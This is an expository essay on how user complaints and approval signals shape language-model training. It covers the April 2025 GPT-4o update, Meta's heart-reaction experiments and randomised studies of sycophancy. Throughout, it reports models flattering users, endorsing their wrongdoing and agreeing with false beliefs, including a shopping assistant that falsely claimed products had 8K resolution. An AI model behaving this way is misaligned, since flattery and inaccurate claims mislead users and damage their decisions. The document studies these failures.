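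### Training on complaints

Repairing one reply is easier than using complaints to improve a model for everyone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) searched conversation logs for negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write better replies, either from scratch or using the feedback. They then trained two smaller models on 20,000 of these replies at a time.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on replies that used the feedback scored higher than models trained on replies written from scratch in three of four comparisons, and about the same in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored lower in all four. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions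 less closely.

Liu and colleagues counted a mixture of messages as negative feedback, including rephrased requests and requests for missing information, so "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" qualifies. Under this definition, 85 of the 86 user messages they labelled from the fifth turn onwards in one set of logs contained feedback. When labelling every message in a conversation, their automatic detector found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none.

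Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of user feedback to biased judges. That may be part of the explanation, since Liu and colleagues used automated judges throughout. But with GPT-4 as the judge on both benchmarks, scores rose on one and fell on the other, so a general bias against feedback can't explain the whole pattern. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions. They expect their findings to apply to training too but haven't shown it.

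Whether training on complaints helps also depends on the method. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired each reply that had dissatisfied a user with a new reply from the model being trained, and treated the new one as better. The model had the user's complaint as input when it wrote the new reply. After two rounds of training, WildBench scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a smaller model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for a larger one. Complaints can therefore improve a model modestly, even on the benchmark where Liu and colleagues saw losses.

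### Testimony and symptoms

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all complaints as the same kind of evidence. A complaint can be testimony, meaning a claim about the answer, such as "this function crashes when the list is empty". Anyone can check that claim by running the function with an empty list, whatever the user's mood. A complaint can also be a symptom of a mood, like "ugh" or a row of exclamation marks. A symptom contains no claim about the answer to check, and the mood itself can't be checked directly.

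Many complaints both express dissatisfaction and make a claim about the answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) lists messages that students sent to ChatGPT. One begins "thats wrong its A", which a teacher could check against the answer key. Another contains "THis IS NOT rght", a claim so vague that checking it means going through the whole answer again. The capitals express irritation but don't help locate a mistake.

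"Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" also has two parts. "Fine. Whatever" is at most a symptom of dissatisfaction. "Just give me the code" suggests that the user wanted code and hasn't received it, which the assistant can check in its previous reply. If that reply contained no code, it was incomplete, whether the user is angry, tired or joking.

Users can also point out errors without being upset. In the Japanese data that Saito and colleagues collected, one user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but didn't mark the reply as dissatisfying. A system that detects only displeasure could miss this correction, even though the assistant needs it.

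Some complaints are about what the user wants. "SHORTER" is excellent evidence that this person wants a shorter bio, because nobody knows that better, but it isn't evidence that the bio contained a mistake or that other people would find it too long. *WildFeedback* (2024) includes mismatched style and unrealistic expectations among its categories of dissatisfaction. An assistant can usually satisfy a style preference immediately, but a company that trained its model on every such request would impose some users' preferences on the rest.

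This distinction explains why the studies can all be right. Saito and colleagues tried to infer users' dissatisfaction from messages that often made no complaint, and did only slightly better than chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected one person's taste and gave a model the content of the rest, and the model repaired more replies. Liu and colleagues trained on corrections, preferences and detector mistakes together, with mixed results. The distinction doesn't settle how to train on complaints, because a model can still generalize wrongly from a true correction.

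### What objections and silence reveal

A complaint that is too vague to check is still evidence that the answer was wrong if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose 10 per cent of an assistant's answers are wrong, and users object to 40 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
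|---|---|---|---|
| User objects | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| User doesn't object | 60 | 855 | 915 |

When a user objects to an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 10 per cent to 47 per cent (40 out of 85 objections). That is a very good reason to check the answer, but not to change it without checking, since more than half of the objections are to right answers.

The company learns much less from silence. When a user doesn't complain, the chance that the answer was wrong falls only from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent (60 out of 915), and users don't object to most of the wrong answers. They may not notice a mistake, or may find it quicker to fix it themselves.

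Dissatisfied users may also leave. Saito and colleagues had to drop 50 of 157 English dialogues because the user wrote nothing after the reply they had marked as dissatisfying. Any detector that depends on the next message would miss these users, who could be among the most dissatisfied. Leaving is also ambiguous. At Google, developers whose messages had a more negative tone were somewhat less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

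When users rarely give feedback, silence is very weak evidence that an answer was right. If 10 per cent of answers were wrong, and users clicked thumbs-down on 2 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the right ones, an answer with no click would still have a 9.9 per cent chance of being wrong. A company that counted every unrated reply as a success would learn almost nothing about its mistakes.

The value of an objection also depends on how often people object to right answers. If they objected to 30 per cent of right answers instead of 5, there would be 270 objections to right answers and 40 to wrong ones. An objection would then raise the chance of an error from 10 per cent to only 13 per cent. People could easily object this often when the right answer is unwelcome.

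### Right answers that people dislike

A correct refusal can still annoy people. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate an AI system's responses to 18 factual questions. Some responses were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals, worded "I am unable to answer that question" or something very similar.

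People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and both kinds of answer together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so the false answers hadn't fooled everyone.

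When there were only two refusals, adding a short reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Giving a reason didn't change whether a refusal was justified, so the change in satisfaction can't be evidence about whether refusing was right.

The experiment probably doesn't represent every refusal. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and didn't need the answers. All the questions had known answers, so a better system could have answered them, and some displeasure at a refusal was reasonable. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere, so most complaints in those logs must have had other causes. Liu and colleagues also noticed users praising a model for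 answering requests it should have refused.

Bad news can have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose someone asks whether their visa allows them to work, and the correct answer is no. "That's ridiculous" may be a reaction to the law, to the assistant or to both, and it gives the assistant no reason to change its answer. If the user says "That rule changed in March", the assistant has a reason to check the current rules, which would show whether its answer was right.

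Corrections are harder to deliver because the user already believes something else. One student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The student gives a reason, but it is weak because someone who scored 84 may well have lost marks on that question. The student could still be right, so the assistant should work through the problem again. If it reaches the same answer, the student's annoyance is not evidence against that answer.

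A user's annoyance at a correct answer may still be a sign that the explanation was unclear. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be frustrated by a correct response they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. A user who keeps objecting to a correct answer may need a worked example or simpler wording, and the assistant can provide either without changing the answer.

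## Treating approval as proof of good behaviour

Users can dislike correct answers and like bad ones. Approval of bad answers matters more for training, because AI companies train models on approval signals, which are scores built from reactions such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a decision to keep chatting. A company that trains or selects models with such a score assumes, at least roughly, that the replies people like are good. That assumption can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

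### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably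 made the sycophancy worse. Its post doesn't separate the effects of each change.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

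An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use each version. The new reward had trained the model to do well on similar measures, such as thumbs-ups, so a good result shows that the training worked but not that the replies were good. The only warning was the experts' vague unease, which was more about tone and style than sycophancy.

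OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try certain updates early. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" instead.

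### How the weights can favour flattery

Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan. An honest reply explains why the plan will probably lose money, and a flattering one praises it. The two replies might compare like this, using invented scores.

| | Main reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval carries a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

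honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one when w, the weight on approval, is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply 0.66. At 45 per cent, the honest reply scores 0.665 and the flattering reply 0.68. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns.

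The 43 per cent threshold depends on how clearly the main reward separates the two replies. If the honest reply leads by a on the main reward and the flattering one leads by b on approval, flattery wins when the weight on approval exceeds a / (a + b). If a were only 0.05 and b stayed the same, a weight of just over 11 per cent would be enough. Such a small lead seems most likely in personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer to reward.

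Several signals can also add up. Suppose thumbs ratings and another signal, such as whether people keep chatting, each carry 25 per cent of the weight, and the second signal scores each reply the same as the thumbs ratings do. With either signal alone, the honest reply would still outscore the flattering one, 0.725 to 0.6. With both, the flattering reply wins, 0.7 to 0.65. A company that tested each change separately would find no problem. This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself.

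Collecting more ratings wouldn't help if raters favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It concludes that sycophancy comes from people's preferences, not from a failure to model them accurately. Developers could subtract points when a reply agrees with the user, which is fairly simple if they can detect agreement reliably. But users are often right, and a penalty that ignored this would teach a model to contradict them even when they are right. The paper gives more weight to whether developers can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of training on preferences.

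### Two experiments at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave one to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and Meta tested these on real users. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

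| Weight on predicted hearts | Share of total weight | Change in hearts received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 9% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 23% | +28% |

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Han and colleagues considered the middle version a good compromise because it lost little helpfulness. Their shares aren't directly comparable with the 3/7 above, because they applied each reward to a different set of prompts.

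Training too heavily on heart reactions made the chatbot repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends well. The prediction model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely react well to a refusal.

This happened even though approval was easy to predict. Across ten earlier chatbot models, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But Han and colleagues warn that the prediction, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone.

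Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took a stricter view in *CharacterFlywheel*, their paper on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged models that predict user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, even though people use these characters largely for entertainment and company, where approval ought to be a better guide than it is for medical advice.

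Nie and colleagues found several biases in their prediction model. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it when they get the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a chat, which favours thanks and goodbyes. The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, so it partly credited the latest reply for a good mood that began before it. They kept the predictions only as an additional score for choosing training examples.

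### What Claude users approved of

The Meta experiments show that approval can make a chatbot more cheerful. Anthropic's data suggest that people may also approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 checked each one for three risks.

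- Distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are conspiring against them.
- Distorted value judgments, as when a user lets Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- Distorted actions, as when a user has Claude write their messages to a romantic interest and sends them unchanged.

The researchers then compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up with the average for all rated interactions. They did the same for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened.

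| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The top row is the most worrying. Users who had adopted false beliefs hadn't noticed Claude's mistake, so they wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and tended to rate the conversation well.

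Users who had acted on Claude's advice sometimes came back with regrets, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their low ratings don't show that users usually discover bad advice and report it, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used to decide that a distortion had happened, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Users chose whether to rate, and Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate conversations that were notably good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might be for a well-written paragraph in a chat that also contained a dangerous claim. No one can know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for personal guidance may also rate more generously than others. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every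 subject area, so subject matter probably doesn't explain it, but differences between people still could.

These conversations are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. A typical thumbs-up is therefore not evidence about this problem. The important factor for training is the direction of the bias when the problem does arise.

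Instead of training on raw ratings, companies can use a preference model, which learns from human judgments to score replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts, such as a request to confirm a dubious claim, to elicit risky replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the preference model favoured risky replies, these should have become more common among the selected answers as the sets grew.

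The share of risky replies changed little. This preference model didn't show the strong bias that the raw ratings suggest, but using it didn't protect users either. In terms of the weighting example, the honest reply had almost no lead on the main reward. These prompts don't represent real conversations, but if the same is true there, even a small weight on approval could favour the risky reply.

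### Whether flattery causes the approval

Observational data can't establish whether people approve of a reply because it flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with randomised experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

A study of 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, found that on average they endorsed what a user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, even though the forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Newer models may do this less. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

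The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had blamed for a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

| Effect of the endorsing replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
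|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, trusted the AI more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Because replies were assigned at random, they must have caused these differences. An approval signal would therefore have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

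The effect also appeared in participants' letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

A less friendly tone wouldn't solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral, machine-like ones, and the style made no significant difference to how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A neutral style may also hide the flattery. Stanford University (2026) describes a test in which a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. According to the university, people couldn't tell when an AI was being overly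 agreeable.

The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. This matters little for training, since the critical reply scores lower either way. A more serious limit is that nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct in thinking they were right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one interaction, not whether they later reconciled.

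In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng agrees that sycophancy is a "predictable by-product" of rewards based on user preference, but questions the study's comparison with people. In a passage quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argues that online commenters and experts may be franker than the people we talk to, who also flatter one another. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic, and fewer people might want to use it.

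In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict because many users expect AI to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. It is still unknown whether close friends would flatter as much as the models. Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but it doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared AI-written replies with each other.

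### Are users the best judges of their own interests?

One defence of approval signals is that users know what is good for them better than an AI company does. A company that overrides their ratings replaces their judgment with its staff's, who know very little about any particular user's life. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for risky conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and argue that an AI that imposed its own values on users would also disempower them.

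Treating approval as proof is reasonable for taste, tone and format. If someone likes short paragraphs and no emoji, no further fact could show they are mistaken. It is also reasonable when people can check the result before they rate it, for example by running code. The main danger in these cases is generalising from one user to everyone else.

Approval doesn't prove good behaviour when people can't check the facts they are rating. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets a confident yes. They may give a thumbs-up out of relief, but that can't show that the combination is safe, since they asked because they didn't know. Similarly, the user who writes "Fine. Whatever. Just give me the code" may approve of the next reply because it finally contains code, before finding out whether the code works.

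Approval is also poor proof of good behaviour when the effects come later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In one, researchers randomly assigned participants to sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI advice, or to no AI, and followed their attitudes to their relationships over time. A user who clicks thumbs-up after the first chat can't account for gradual changes in those attitudes.

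Approval sometimes reflects a knowing choice of comfort. Someone who has just been through a breakup may want sympathy now and analysis next week, and an assistant can respect that because users have the final say on what they want. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so their approval wasn't an informed choice of flattery, and it doesn't show that they got what they wanted.

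People's approval can also depend on what they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people asked only for their immediate preference favoured a model's original replies over those of a retrained version. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, but not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify either criterion, so a company can't be sure which one a user is applying.

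### Asking again later

If people give unreliable ratings because they don't know how things will turn out, a company could ask them again once they know. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. They trained one version of a small language model on ratings given straight after a chat, and another on ratings given after the rater saw what happened next. A larger language model simulated both the customers and the outcomes.

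The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the assistant about the products' features. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and were given the option to return it. Finally, all participants rated the assistant again.

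| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before participants knew the outcome, the two assistants looked equally good to them, so an A/B test on immediate ratings could easily have picked the worse one. In one test conversation, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while one trained on hindsight correctly said that none did. Participants were much better judges once they had the facts, which supports a modified version of the defence, that informed users may be good judges of whether advice served them.

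Delayed ratings would be harder to use in ordinary life than in the study by Liang and colleagues, where buyers were told a clear outcome. Many people never find out how their decisions turned out. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users who had adopted false beliefs were still pleased with Claude, and waiting another month wouldn't necessarily correct those beliefs. Someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may lose the friendship without ever learning that an apology would have saved it.

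The people who answer a later survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an assistant's advice helps 600 of 1,000 users and harms the other 400. If 30 per cent of the users who benefited respond, but only 10 per cent of those who were harmed do, the company gets 180 good ratings and 40 bad ones. It would conclude that 82 per cent of users benefited, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

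Instead of surveying users, a company could measure whether they keep using the product. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. They also caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies. A more basic problem is that sycophancy makes people more willing to come back, as Cheng and colleagues found. If OpenAI measured "long-term user satisfaction" by how many users return, it could reward the sycophancy it was trying to remove.

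Delayed ratings are therefore most useful when the company asks about a definite result, such as whether the replacement part fitted or whether the user returned the television. Advice about a quarrel rarely has such a result, so developers need a test that doesn't depend on approval. For example, a tester could describe the same quarrel in two separate chats, once from each person's side. If the model blames the other person entirely in both, it has given bad advice in at least one, even if both people would have clicked thumbs-up.

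## Systems that change their behaviour to suit the user's emotion

Emotional adaptation means that a system estimates what a particular user feels and changes its tone, content or permissions accordingly. This differs from the general tendency to please people that a model can learn from training on approval. Rerouting a conversation in a crisis is an extreme form of emotional adaptation. Milder forms include a tutor that encourages a frustrated student and an assistant that apologises to a user it takes to be angry.

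*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) distinguishes personalisation, which adapts a system to the individual user, from personality, meaning human-like traits, such as friendliness, that a system may show to everyone. Researchers have tested personalisation with tutoring software that responds to students' emotions, and personality with language models trained to sound warm. Nobody designed the warm models to adapt to a user's mood, but they made more mistakes when users sounded sad.

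### Tutors that respond to boredom, confusion and frustration

Human tutors spend about half their time dealing with students' feelings about their work, according to The Hechinger Report's *Computer tutors can read students' emotions*. Developers have tried to make tutoring software respond to those feelings too.

AutoTutor is a program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. It asks a question that takes several sentences to answer, then uses hints and prompts to help the student build a full answer. The psychologists Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser helped develop a version that also responds to emotion. It uses cues from the conversation and the student's posture and face to classify the student as bored, confused, frustrated or neutral. The classifier was right about half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

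The tutor then follows a set of rules to choose what to say, based on the emotion just detected, the classifier's confidence, the previous emotion, the student's ability so far and the quality of the latest answer. D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, give the example of a confused student who hears that "some of this material can be confusing" and that they will get it if they keep going. An animated face and a synthesised voice express matching concern. The tutor blames the material or itself for the feeling, never the student. Its hints and explanations still depend only on the student's answers.

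In the main experiment, 84 students had two 30-minute sessions with either the original tutor or the emotional one, assigned at random. Students who knew little about the subject learned more with the emotional tutor, but only in the second session. Students who already knew a lot learned less with it in the first session. Learning gains grew from the first session to the second with the emotional tutor, but levelled off with the original. Students who had used the emotional tutor also did better on later tests that required them to transfer what they had learned.

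These results don't show that reading students' emotions helped. The two tutors differed in how much encouragement they gave as well as in whether they detected emotions, and beginners may benefit from encouragement whenever it comes. Since the classifier was wrong about half the time, many students presumably received sympathy for a feeling they didn't have. A fairer comparison would include a third tutor that gave the same encouragement at random moments.

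A physics tutor called UNC-ITSPOKE was tested with a control of this kind. It checked students' spoken answers for uncertainty and gave extra explanation when an answer was correct but hesitant. Some students received the extra explanations at random points instead, and others received none. D'Mello and colleagues also describe GazeTutor, which used an eye tracker to detect when a student had stopped paying attention, told them where to look and repeated what they had missed.

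| Tutor | What it detected | Learners | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional AutoTutor | Boredom, confusion, frustration | 84 | Beginners gained in the second session; advanced students lost out in the first |
| UNC-ITSPOKE | Uncertainty | 72 | Slightly better than both controls, but not significantly |
| GazeTutor | Inattention | 48 | Better on deep reasoning; large gains for high-aptitude students, somewhat lower for low-aptitude students |

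UNC-ITSPOKE's biggest problem was its detector, whose errors gave the system fewer chances to respond. GazeTutor improved scores without changing how motivated or engaged students said they were. It also helped the most able students most, while AutoTutor's emotional version helped those who knew least. These two results don't contradict each other, because aptitude differs from prior knowledge. The average score can therefore rise even when one group would have done better without the adaptation.

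Even with an accurate detector, designers would still have to decide how a tutor should respond. Confusion is unpleasant, but D'Mello and colleagues think the effort of resolving it probably leads to deeper learning. One program deliberately confuses students by having two on-screen characters contradict each other and asking the student to intervene. A tutor that soothed every confused student could remove some of that effort.

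Language models have since made emotional software much easier to build, because they can interpret free text without handwritten rules. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track, understand or manage their emotions. Of these, 25 appeared in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026. The people who tested the tools were mostly young and at universities, so the results may not apply to older people or those outside universities. Most of the tools ran on older versions of GPT, and only one study used GPT-5.

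### Models trained to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style affects a model's factual accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

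Each model answered questions from four tests with checkable answers, before and after warmth training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The researchers also gave each question an extra sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much the answer mattered. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

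| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For every 1,000 questions, the warm models gave about 119 more wrong answers than the originals when the user added a sad remark, and about 74 more without the remark. In one illustration, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap between the warm models and the originals.

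Subtler mistakes may be harder to notice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

This experiment avoids the main difficulty in studying emotion inference because researchers can measure the harm without knowing how anyone feels. The capital of France is the same whatever the user's mood. The researchers wrote the sad sentences themselves, so the result concerns expressed emotion, and a cheerful person who typed the same sentence would receive the same errors.

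### Was warmth the cause?

Extra training of any kind can damage a model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore checked several other explanations.

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
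- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

The cold models provide the most convincing evidence, because they had the same amount of training on the same topics as the warm ones. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested cold versions of only two models. The later version added GPT-4o and found the same broad pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold replies may still differ in ways other than warmth.

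Instructing a model to be warm in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. But when users also stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. This matters because system prompts are much cheaper than training, and many small companies use them to give their chatbots a personality.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and agreement may occur together in the text they write. Human raters may also have rewarded warm replies over correct ones during earlier training. In either case, training a model to be warmer could strengthen a tendency it already had.

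These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone alone didn't affect how right people felt in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone through training and found that the content changed too. A warm tone may be harmless in itself, even though training a model to use it makes false statements more likely.

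The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. All five models are old, and large companies use more elaborate training that might preserve accuracy. Messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may also be fairly rare. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The study is good evidence that companies can't assume a change in style will leave accuracy unchanged, but much weaker evidence about how often today's assistants mislead sad users.

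### Adaptation without a rule

The warm models made more mistakes with sad users without any rule requiring it. A language model can adapt to a user without instructions because it forms internal representations of that user. As it processes a message, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to inferences about the user.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Transluce, describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate for the euro. Such guesses are often useful, but the paper warns that a model might also infer that a user is paranoid and reinforce their fears.

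To find out what a model has inferred, Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a second language model that reads the first one's activations and answers questions about them. They scored the decoder against the first model's "revealed belief", meaning the assumptions about the user that show in its later answers. For example, they added a request for an imaginary obituary to the end of a real conversation and checked whether the model wrote about a man or a woman.

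On these conversations, the decoder matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73 per cent of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to direct questions did so 56 per cent of the time. With a larger model, the decoder was right about the user 47 per cent of the time and direct answers were right at most 26 per cent, so asking a more capable model what it assumes may be less informative.

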